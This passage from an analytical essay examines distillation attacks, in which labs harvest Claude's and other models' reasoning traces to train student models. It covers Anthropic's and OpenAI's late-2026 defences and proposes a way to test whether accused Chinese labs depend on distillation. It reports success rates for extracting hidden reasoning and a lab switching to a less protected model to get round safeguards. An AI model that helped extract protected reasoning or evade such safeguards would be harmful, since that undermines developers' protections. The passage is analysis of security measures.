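Recent restrictions on access may provide a better test. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new defences had cut the amount of data that distillers harvest from Claude by about 90 to 99 per cent. The defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning traces, which were more useful to a student model than summaries in Anthropic's own experiment. OpenAI and Google share Anthropic's concern, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). In November OpenAI reported a similar improvement. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract hidden reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

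It is too early to see the effect of the defences on Chinese models. China Daily's figure of 3 per cent appeared three days before Anthropic's announcement. Some of the defences date from the end of August, but models released this autumn could still have trained on text from before then. The laboratories can also reuse the text they saved, although it will become less valuable as better American models appear. Because a training run takes three months or more, the first models to show the full effect will probably appear in 2027.

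The remaining exchanges could also be useful. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90 to 99 per cent, 1.5 to 15 million would remain over three months. DeepSeek made its six student models with 800,000 examples, and Anthropic has found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. A laboratory that loses access to Claude can also turn to a less protected model. Anthropic says Zhipu did this when it found Fable 5's safeguards too strong.

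If distillation is the core of these companies' development, their lag should grow markedly in 2027 and stay larger. On Xu's account, the setback would be temporary and worst for the independent laboratories. The lag could also grow for unrelated reasons, such as a chip shortage or faster American progress, but these would affect ByteDance too. If the accused laboratories fall further behind and ByteDance does not, that would be much stronger evidence that they depend on distillation than any count of exchanges.
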